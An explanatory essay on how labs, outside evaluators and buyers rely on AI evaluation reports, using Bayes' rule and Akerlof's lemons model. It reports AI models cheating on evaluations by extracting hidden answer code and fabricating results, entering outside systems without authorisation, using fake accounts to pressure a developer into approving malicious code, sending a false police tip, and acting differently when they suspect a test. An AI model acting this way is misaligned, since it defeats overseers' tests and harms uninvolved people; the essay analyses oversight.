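# Third-Party AI Evaluation Reports: What Labs Know, What Reports Reveal and What Buyers Can Trust

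## Who writes AI evaluation reports and who relies on them

An AI evaluation report is a published document containing claims about an AI system's safety or quality, supported by tests or reviewed evidence. It involves three parties. The *lab* is the company that develops the model and has inside knowledge of it. The *evaluator* is an outside organisation that tests the system or reviews the lab's evidence about it. The *buyer* is anyone who didn't build the system but must decide whether to rely on it, such as a company choosing a coding assistant, a government department, an insurer deciding whether to cover damage the system causes, or an individual user.

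Buyers seldom have the staff or access to test a leading model properly, so they mostly read what others publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how labs draw on inside access but have a stake in what they report, while outsiders, who may have no such stake, often can't see enough to judge the risk.

Until recently there was little outside work to read. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user, and labs sometimes used evaluators without naming them. Labs had also begun to write risk reports, in which they argue at length that the danger from a given model is low, and to invite criticism of them. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, reviewed Anthropic's pilot report in October 2025. Anthropic later explained in *An update on independent evaluators*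 (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but some of the relevant information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows that information to outsiders, who then publish their conclusions.

Accidents in 2026 made outside evaluation more urgent. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed testing incidents of their own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the evaluator Apollo Research argued that the usual outside test, run shortly before release, could not have caught such incidents because they arose much earlier in development. On September 29, executives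 of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator among other controls. The accord creates no legal duty, though President Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026). Labs have since started to place evaluators inside their organisations, but there is still no standard for what a rigorous audit involves, as Krywko noted in *Scientific American* in September.

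### One report, from test to purchase

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of mid-2026, is a useful example because of how it went wrong. Before launch, OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version, and the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning text the model produces before it answers. OpenAI also filled in a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026). METR set out to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of tasks, measured by how long they would take a human, that the model completes half the time.

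METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any public model it had tested with the same set-up. By cheating it means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The result then depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
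|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, mainly because the long-term trend and the other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's communications and legal teams reviewed and approved the text, and METR published it on June 26. According to R&D World, OpenAI gave a group of "trusted partners" access to the model the same day. Business readers read about the finding in outlets such as eWeek, which used the headline *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*.

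Suppose a software firm is deciding whether to let Sol write and test code with little supervision. Its managers have probably seen a time horizon in the press and a coding score from OpenAI, but METR's most useful finding for them is that the model sometimes attacks the tests it is supposed to satisfy. The firm might reasonably buy the model anyway and pay a person to check its work. METR was assessing catastrophic risk, so the firm has to work out for itself what the findings imply about ordinary software.

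### What the claims are about

It helps to separate four kinds of claim, all of which occur in the documents about Sol.

A *capability* claim is about what the system can do, such as finish an eleven-hour task half the time, while a *quality* claim is about how well and how dependably it does the job the buyer needs done. R&D World quotes OpenAI admitting to "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results." That admission concerns quality, and a high capability score doesn't offset it.

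A *safety* claim is that serious harm is unlikely under stated conditions. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats the model as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and claims that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. This claim is as much about the safeguards as the model. A claim about *company practice* concerns what the lab does. METR took some reassurance from OpenAI's monitoring of internal use and from its decision not to train against the chain of thought, because such training would give the model a reason to hide its intentions there.

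Evidence that supports one kind of claim may do little to support another. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, could not test whether the final configuration of the safeguards worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. No amount of capability testing would have shown whether the safeguards worked. A capability test can support a safety claim by itself only if the model is too weak to do the harm in question. METR relied on this reasoning for Sol, but it will stop working as models improve.

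Outside evaluators pay the least attention to company practice. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators focused on capabilities and, increasingly, on tendencies such as deception, but rarely looked at how a lab governs risk. They consider this a serious gap because a model can do harm inside the lab without reaching a customer.

### Who did the checking, and what they checked

People who assess products commonly distinguish three kinds of evaluation. In a *first-party* evaluation, the lab assesses its own system. In a *second-party* evaluation, the customer or someone acting for the customer assesses it. In a *third-party* evaluation, the assessor is independent of both. Independence is a matter of degree, and CDT (2025), a technology policy group, grades AI assessments by how independent they are.

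A *system card* is the lab's own (first-party) account of a model and of any outside tests described there. METR's post about Sol reports an *outside test*. In an *outside review*, the reviewer judges the argument in a document the lab has written, usually a risk report. A *certificate* is a short statement that a system or company has met a standard fixed beforehand. Certificates suit busy buyers, who need only look for the pass, but a pass is only as reliable as the standard and whoever applied it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has said that the science is too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe.

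Buyers can't reliably tell from a report's label which of these types it is. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* warns that people use "audit", "evaluation" and "red teaming" sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for very different activities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading labs, counts three functions as third-party assessment: confirming the lab's work, testing its claims by other methods, and supplementing its staff with outside expertise. The Forum says supplementary work is less about evaluating safety claims than about adding skills or capacity. So a buyer who reads that "external experts" took part in testing should not assume that anyone checked the lab's conclusions.

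Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a useful distinction between outsiders who *generate facts* and outsiders who *analyse evidence*. Those who generate facts run tests to establish something new, while those who analyse evidence take facts, most of them from the lab, and ask what conclusion they support. Shlegeris complains that influential papers on AI auditing conflate the two, although the skills seem very different. He also suspects that, in the period of greatest risk, outsiders should generate only a small part of the relevant facts and the lab should report the rest.

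METR's attempt to measure Sol's time horizon is an example of fact generation, while its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is an example of evidence analysis. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey about how people used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including results from its own evaluations.

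METR endorsed Anthropic's conclusion in that review but rejected the argument for it, so "METR agrees with Anthropic" would be an accurate but misleading summary. METR's verdict on the next report was also mixed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

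Fact-finding can fail because the test is bad, and analysis can fail even when the reasoning is sound, because the facts are wrong or incomplete. Analysts usually have to trust the lab for those facts. One report can contain both activities. In the report on Sol, after the measurement broke down, METR based its conclusion partly on scores that OpenAI supplied. A reader who took the whole report for an independent test would trust it too much.

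### Information structure

What a reader can conclude from a report depends on the *information structure*, meaning who knows what, when they learn it, and what they can prove to others. For example, OpenAI knew how it had trained its model Sol and what had gone wrong during internal use. METR learned some of this before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement. Buyers learned what METR published, on the day the first customers got the model.

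METR said that OpenAI had shared internal incidents with it, but readers could not inspect them. METR also warned that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. It reported an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and said it had changed no conclusions as a result. A buyer who doubts METR's account has little other evidence to check it against.

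### How far a favourable report should move a buyer

Suppose a buyer sorts systems into "good" and "bad" by whatever standard matters to the purchase, and then sees a favourable report. Bayes' rule gives the confidence the buyer should now have:

P(good | report) = P(report | good) × P(good) ÷ [P(report | good) × P(good) + P(report | bad) × P(bad)]

Here P(good) is the probability the buyer gives to the system being good before reading the report, and P(report | bad) is the chance that a bad system would get the same favourable report.

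A favourable report is stronger evidence that a system is good when fewer bad systems receive one. If an evaluator assesses 100 good systems and 100 bad ones, and gives favourable reports to 95% of the good and 60% of the bad, then 95 of the 155 favourable reports belong to good systems. A favourable report therefore raises a buyer's confidence that a system is good from 50% to only about 61%. If a stricter evaluator still passes 95% of the good systems but only 10% of the bad ones, 95 of the 105 favourable reports belong to good systems, and the buyer's confidence rises to about 90%.

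Good systems passed 95% of the time in both cases. If the lenient evaluator passed all of them, the buyer's confidence would rise only from 61% to 62.5%. A favourable report is informative only to the extent that a bad system would have failed to get it. In the next table, the pass rate for good systems stays at 95% and the other two quantities vary.

| Confidence before the report | Bad systems pass 95% of the time | 60% | 10% | 1% |
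|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 28% | 70% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 61% | 90% | 99% |
| 80% | 80% | 86% | 97% | over 99% |

Leniency mostly reduces the value of a pass. If the lenient evaluator fails a system, confidence in it still drops from 50% to about 11%, close to the 5% that follows a failure under the strict evaluator.

In practice, no report states the chance that a bad system would have passed, so the buyer has to estimate it from how the evaluator worked. The software firm, for example, has to judge the claim that Sol can handle tasks of more than 270 hours. If the evaluator counts cheating as success, a model that games tests can earn that figure as easily as one that does the work, so the figure should barely change the firm's opinion of Sol. Weak tests have the same effect. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports one tester's view that testing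 models responsibly on serious, unpublished software flaws would mean buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. An evaluator who can't afford that may pass a dangerous model because the test was too easy.

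## What labs know about their systems that outsiders do not

What a lab can keep from the evaluator partly determines how easily a bad system can earn a favourable report. *Private information* means facts relevant to a claim that one party has and the others cannot see. A lab has three kinds. *Hidden quality* is how good or safe the system really is. *Hidden conduct* is how the lab trained, tested and guarded the system. *Hidden evidence* is results the lab has obtained but not shown.

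Outsiders can learn some of this information more easily than the rest. Anyone with access to a released model can test it and learn something about its quality. A lab's conduct is harder to infer from the product, so finding out about it usually takes records or conversations with staff. Outsiders may see no sign of unpublished results, and they can't ask for a document unless they suspect it exists.

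### Quality, conduct and evidence

Outsiders find it hardest to judge a model's quality when they can't use it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, its top model, and that it did not plan to release (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). An unreleased model can already be helping to shape its successor inside the lab while the public record ends with the previous generation (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). A regulator or the lab's insurer would want to know how capable that model is, but can't find out by testing the models on sale.

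Training data is a good example of hidden conduct, since labs seldom publish a full account of it. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model can solve 60% of such questions without having seen them. If 30 of the questions were in its training data and it remembers the answers, it will get those 30 right plus 60% of the other 70, for a score of 72. A buyer can't tell this score from a 72 earned by a better model that hadn't seen the questions. The lab can at least search its training data for the questions, and some evaluators keep their questions secret to prevent the problem.

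Outsiders also see little of labs' safeguards and supervision. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risk, but they don't show whether it followed the plan. Most such efforts remain voluntary. Anthropic acknowledged in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". As a partial remedy, it shared three measurements: how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides up its computing power.

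Labs hold evidence that outsiders rarely see, including incident logs, abandoned tests and the scores of unreleased models. They choose to publish some of it. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour in September 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Internal dissent is disclosed less often. A published conclusion that risk is "low" looks the same whether 19 of 20 internal reviewers agreed with it or only 11 did. METR got unusually close to this kind of evidence for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), when Anthropic showed it a draft review by the company's internal stress-testing team.

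Anthropic again cited misuse and commercial secrecy as reasons for the cuts in one of its public risk reports. A reader who accepts both reasons still doesn't know what the missing text would have changed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi took the August 2026 report as moderately good news, but only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it."

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

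Readers can rarely compare what a lab published with what it wrote privately. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released on August 14, is an exception because METR read both the public version and a private one. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up in its research from its own models, "but not yet by a factor of 2."

Anthropic had a reason to compare itself with that number, because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and when automation is a plausible cause. In the public sentence, Anthropic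 was therefore telling readers that it was still below its own threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) likewise told investors that Anthropic did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast.

The private version expressed less certainty. By Brinsa's account, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times on one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's own review concluded that a crossing was "plausible", which is close to the private text.

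The public sentence would be true whether the best estimate was 1.97 or 1.1. A reader who believes that sentence and knows nothing else might spread their belief evenly between 1 and 2, expect a figure of about 1.5, and give no weight to the possibility that Anthropic had crossed the line. Someone who read the private version would expect a figure close to 2 and might put the chance of a crossing at 40%. If a regulator wanted extra precautions whenever that chance exceeded 25%, it would act after reading the private text but not after reading the public one, even though neither contains a false statement.

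Between the versions, Anthropic replaced an amount with a yes or no, which removed the distance to the threshold, and dropped the uncertainty around its best guess. If the best guess had been 2.03 instead of 1.97, the same style of reporting would have produced the opposite headline from almost the same facts.

The report's conclusions also applied only to the models of July 15, a month before publication. Cotra says that by early November Anthropic had written in its S-1 (the document a company files before selling shares to the public) that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

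Anthropic could have written the public sentence in good faith if it only wanted to say whether the threshold had been crossed. The figure of 1.97 came from a single indicator, and the company's best guess was below two. Anthropic also did not hide in the public version that its confidence had fallen. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company kept its rating of "low" for this risk with "noticeably less conviction", because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models now score too near the top for the tests to tell them apart. The missing detail mattered little to a company choosing a coding assistant, but it could have mattered a good deal to a regulator or insurer that had tied a decision to the threshold. Regulators and insurers would benefit from asking what other values would have made the same sentence true, and from requesting the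 estimate, its range and its date.

Reviewers who can read the private text still don't know everything the lab knows. METR staff also reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could see what Anthropic believed, but they had to take most of the underlying facts from the report.

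### What the lab itself does not know

The private version mostly added doubt. Anthropic did not know whether it had passed a factor of two, so it had no settled answer to keep from the public. The staff survey behind its February judgement had covered only 16 people, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like that. Even with better data, researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about how to interpret it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

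Labs can also fail to know basic facts about their own conduct. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous uses. According to ai.rud.is, it then retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The earlier rating, which outsiders may have relied on, was an honest mistake.

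A smaller incident shows the same weakness. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover what had happened. The Risk Report came out almost four weeks after the tip was sent. If a buyer had asked Anthropic that day whether its models had ever sent false information to the police, Anthropic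 could have honestly answered "not that we know of," even though one had.

Labs can be as uncertain about their systems' capabilities as they are about incidents. Bengio and colleagues describe how several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Outsiders lacked an answer because the companies had not found one, not because the companies were withholding it.

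### Models that suspect a test

Tests are a lab's main way of learning how a model behaves, and they work less well on a model that can recognise them, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on December 2, 2026, the UK institute AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. AISI also found that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the announcement, that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

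Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose a lab runs a model through 1,000 test scenarios and sees no bad behaviour. If the runs are independent and typical of real use, the highest rate of misbehaviour that remains plausible is the *r* that solves

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

where *n* is the number of clean runs and 0.05 corresponds to 95% confidence. For 1,000 runs, *r* is about 0.3%. Now suppose that the model suspected a test in 960 of them, and that its behaviour under suspicion reveals nothing about its behaviour otherwise. Only 40 runs count, and *r* rises to about 7%. The lab has the same spotless record in both cases, but the second leaves room for a model that misbehaves more than twenty times as often.

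That second assumption is deliberately harsh. A model that considers the possibility of a test may dismiss it, or may behave the same way regardless. Anthropic tried to measure more directly whether awareness of the test affected behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of Mythos 5.2's behavioural audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. Readers therefore have good reason to discount the test results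 but cannot tell by how much.

The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it suspects a test, but it may also behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer, who had nothing to do with the test, into approving malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think the setting is artificial.

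Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains this. If the model's developer and its tester cannot agree on the cause, a buyer is unlikely to determine it from a published score.

Anthropic acknowledges much of this ignorance. Its August report lists among its limitations the possibilities that models have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, that capabilities change suddenly as models grow, and that evaluation awareness is more common than it thinks. Its argument also calls for caution because the supporting evidence may not be independent. Anthropic concludes from four lines of evidence that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and still unknown is "very unlikely". It presents two of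 them as making such misalignment "unlikely" and two as making it only "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one only if they could fail separately. A model that recognised tests could undermine both the assessment of the current models and the reassuring experience with earlier ones, which are two of the four.

### Why full disclosure would still leave a buyer uncertain

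In a hypothetical market where labs hide nothing, 800 of 1,000 systems are good and 200 are bad. Each lab tests its own system and gives the buyer every result. Every good system passes, but so do some of the bad ones.

| Share of bad systems the tests catch | Bad systems that pass | Chance that a system that passes is bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 20% |
| 20% | 160 | 17% |
| 60% | 80 | 9% |
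| 90% | 20 | 2% |

If tests catch 60% of bad systems, complete honesty from the labs lowers the buyer's risk from 20% to 9%. Lowering it further requires better tests, because the labs have already disclosed everything they know. If models learn to recognise the tests and the catch rate falls to 20%, the same honesty lowers the risk by only three points, to 17%. The labs may not notice the fall. A lab that still believes its tests catch 90% of bad systems will sincerely report a 2% risk when the true figure is 17%.

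The software firm from the previous section therefore has to estimate both how much the lab knew and left out of a reassuring report, and how likely the lab was to have noticed if something was wrong. Past delays in discovering incidents help with the second estimate. If a lab can take more than two months to discover an incident, its statement that it knows of none is very weak evidence that none occurred in the past two months.

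The firm may also hold evidence that the lab lacks. The false tip was in the Philadelphia site's records from July onwards, though nobody there had reason to connect it with an AI model. A buyer that logs its AI agents' actions and checks the logs may find such incidents before the lab does.

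## Hidden quality and the market for lemons

A buyer who can't tell good systems from bad ones will pay no more for either than an average system is worth. If most buyers are in that position, good systems may disappear from sale, even though buyers want them and labs could supply them at a profit. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains this using second-hand cars. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.

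### How good sellers leave

Akerlof assumes that goods differ in quality, and that sellers know the quality of what they are selling while buyers know only the average. Good and bad goods therefore sell at the same price. He also assumes that owners of high-quality goods will keep them if that price is too low.

Suppose five labs offer coding systems that are worth $100,000, $80,000, $60,000, $40,000 and $20,000 a year to any buyer. Supplying a system, including testing it and maintaining its safeguards, costs the lab 80% of its value to a buyer. If buyers could see quality, all five systems would sell, and buyers and labs would share a total gain of $60,000 a year.

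Buyers who can't see quality will offer the average value, $60,000. The two best systems cost $80,000 and $64,000 to supply, so their labs withdraw. The remaining three are worth only $40,000 on average, and once buyers realise this, they lower their offer.

| Price buyers offer | Value of the systems still on sale | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $60,000, $40,000, $20,000 | $40,000 |
| $40,000 | $40,000, $20,000 | $30,000 |
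| $30,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

Only the worst system finds a buyer, and $56,000 of the possible gain is lost.

In Akerlof's example, no cars are sold. Car quality *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. At a price *p*, only owners whose cars are worth *p* or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2, which is worth 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, to a buyer. At any price, the cars on sale are worth on average at most three-quarters of that price to a buyer, so nobody buys, even though every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner.

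Economists call this process *adverse selection*, in which the terms on offer mainly attract the people the other side least wants to deal with. The term comes from insurance. As the premium rises, healthy people drop out and the insurer is left with customers who expect to claim. Akerlof cites a 1956 American survey in which 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31% of those over 65. Adverse selection may not explain the whole difference, since many older people had left the jobs through which Americans usually got group insurance.

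Hidden quality also weakens labs' incentive to improve their systems. Suppose all five labs are still selling, and the one with the $60,000 system spends $10,000 to make it worth $80,000. The average value rises by $4,000, and so does the price every lab receives. The lab that improved its system loses $6,000 overall, while each of its four competitors gains $4,000.

### Akerlof's premises in the AI market

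The market for AI has not collapsed, and several of Akerlof's premises fit it only loosely. One is that sellers know the quality of what they sell, but labs often don't, as Anthropic's eleven-month gap in its classifiers showed. Akerlof notes that if buyers and sellers have the same estimate of each car's quality, trade goes ahead much as it would if both knew the actual quality. A fault that nobody has noticed can hurt buyers without driving good sellers away, because adverse selection comes from what the lab knows and the buyer doesn't.

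The owner of a good used car can keep driving it if prices fall, but a lab that has already paid to train a model gains little by withholding it. The lab is more likely to spend less on the next model, and the safest cuts are those buyers can't see, such as cuts to testing and safeguards. High-quality models could therefore disappear from the market even if every lab kept selling.

*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) points out that buyers can usually see an AI system's price, speed and interface, but its reliability often stays partly hidden even after use. The many different prices of AI systems can therefore reflect differences in speed without showing buyers which systems are reliable.

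In their theoretical model, two firms compete, and a reliable system is slower and costs more to supply. Only some buyers understand the evidence that it is more reliable. On average, its advantage in buyers' eyes is

perceived advantage = share of buyers who understand × value of reliability − cost of slowness

If reliability is worth $10 per user and slowness costs $3, the reliable system is $7 better. But if only 20% of buyers understand the evidence, buyers value reliability at $2 on average, so the reliable system seems $1 worse. Zhang and colleagues show that under some conditions both firms will then sell the unreliable system, even though society would be better off if one of them sold the reliable one.

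Akerlof also assumes that buyers correctly estimate average quality and refuse to pay more than it is worth. Real buyers may be less careful. Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) let participants buy stock forecasts from algorithms, financial experts and other participants. People offered the most for the algorithms' forecasts, although these were no more accurate than the others. They paid more for the forecasts than they gained from them, and kept overpaying even after repeated, detailed feedback. If buyers of AI systems do the same, bad systems can sell for more than they are worth, and a high price is weak evidence of hidden quality.

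### What buyers learn from use

Buyers can try an AI system before committing to it, which may be the biggest difference from Akerlof's market. The software firm considering Sol, for example, could run it on old projects for a month. How much a trial helps depends on which qualities the firm cares about.

In the usual classification, described in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter), buyers can judge *search goods*, such as clothes, by inspecting them and *experience goods*, such as wine, by consuming them, but can't fully judge *credence goods* even after using them. An earlier survey, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), defines credence goods as those where an expert knows better than the customer what the customer needs. For example, a driver whose car runs again after an expensive repair can't tell whether a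 cheap one would have been enough. The survey cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to have one of seven major operations. Zhang and colleagues use the term more broadly, for quality that remains hard to verify after use.

An AI system has qualities of all these kinds. Its speed is obvious within minutes. If it makes mistakes in 20% of ordinary tasks and a rival makes them in 5%, a firm that checks 100 tasks from each will almost certainly notice the difference. Rare failures are much harder to detect.

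Suppose a good system makes a disastrous mistake once in 100,000 tasks and a bad one once in 10,000. A firm has a system that it thinks is equally likely to be good or bad, and runs 1,000 tasks on it without a disaster. A good system would avoid disaster in that many tasks 99% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, so the firm's confidence that its system is good should rise from 50% to just 52%. But if each disaster costs $1 million, a bad system costs on average $90 more per task than a good one, or $90,000 more over 1,000 tasks.

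Common mistakes can stay hidden too if nobody finds out the right answer. *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025) studied this in an online experiment with 1,565 participants. In each of 16 rounds, participants guessed how many dots were in an image, saw an algorithm's estimate and could then revise their guess. In the main part of the experiment, the algorithm sampled only the edges of images whose dots were mostly in the middle, so its estimates were much too low.

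Most participants who got no further help couldn't judge the algorithm's quality. Those who were shown how it worked followed it less, but their guesses didn't improve, apparently because they could see that it was biased but not how to correct for it. Participants who learned the true number after each round did improve. Those who got both kinds of help did no better than those who got neither. Biermann and colleagues caution against generalising from one task, but the result suggests that a buyer's trial should include tasks with known answers. The software firm can test the code that Sol writes, but it will have more trouble finding a security flaw that no test checks for and no attacker has yet used.

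Reputation has the same limits. Akerlof mentions brand names, guarantees and licences as institutions that can counteract hidden quality. A brand name can do this because customers can punish a disappointing brand by buying less from it, but they must first notice the fault and know who is responsible. Labs also replace their models often, so a customer's good experience with one model is only partial evidence about the next one sold under the same name.

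Buyers could instead wait for failures to become public, but *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) warns that this could expose customers and the public to harm in the meantime. The paper also notes that customers who can't assess a system's risk can't adjust what they will pay for it.

### Harms that never reach the buyer

In Akerlof's market, the person who buys a lemon suffers the consequences, but with AI, someone else may suffer them. Axios reported that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing in July 2026. The test harmed Hugging Face, which had not commissioned it, before any customer had a say.

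Suppose an AI agent causes $20 of expected harm to its buyer and $80 to other people, and a $50 safeguard would prevent all of it. The safeguard is worth having because it prevents $100 of expected harm, but even a perfectly informed buyer who cared only about their own costs would pay no more than $20 for it. A better evaluation report wouldn't persuade that buyer to pay $50, though it might help a regulator who could require the safeguard.

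How much the market rewards safety therefore depends partly on who bears the harm. In the theoretical model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build on an AI model bear some of the costs when it is unsafe. The developer can therefore charge them more for access to a safer model, and competition between these businesses generally leads to more investment in safety. In practice, this works only if the businesses can tell which model is safer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a less favourable case, in which companies have less reason to prevent harms because they are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. One of its examples is intimate imagery made without consent, where the victims suffer harm that the developer doesn't.

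### An experiment with AI lemons

Hidden quality may also keep people from using good systems. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) predicts that adverse selection will matter most when an AI agent is new and the public has little experience with it. Customers may then pay less for agents and adopt them slowly, which gives the agents fewer chances to learn from real work.

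In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how people behave in such a market. They recruited 330 people online, and each made ten decisions about whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. Each time, participants could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. After every decision, they learned whether the answer was right, and each right answer earned them 30 coins, worth about ten US cents.

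Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Participants didn't know the number, but they knew it stayed the same. The researchers replaced the systems after each decision, so nobody could find a good one and stick with it.

The groups also differed in what they could see. With *no disclosure*, participants saw only the systems' names. With *partial disclosure*, they also saw a label giving each system's accuracy in testing. All the good systems had a high-accuracy label, but so did a third of the bad ones, which had done well in testing but failed in use because of poor training data. With *full disclosure*, participants also saw the quality of the training data, which revealed which systems were bad. Each of the six groups with no or partial disclosure had 50 people. The full-disclosure group had 30, and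 nine of its ten systems were bad.

A label should change a participant's beliefs in the same way that a favourable report should change a buyer's:

P(good | high label) = (1 − λ)γ ÷ [(1 − λ)γ + λβ]

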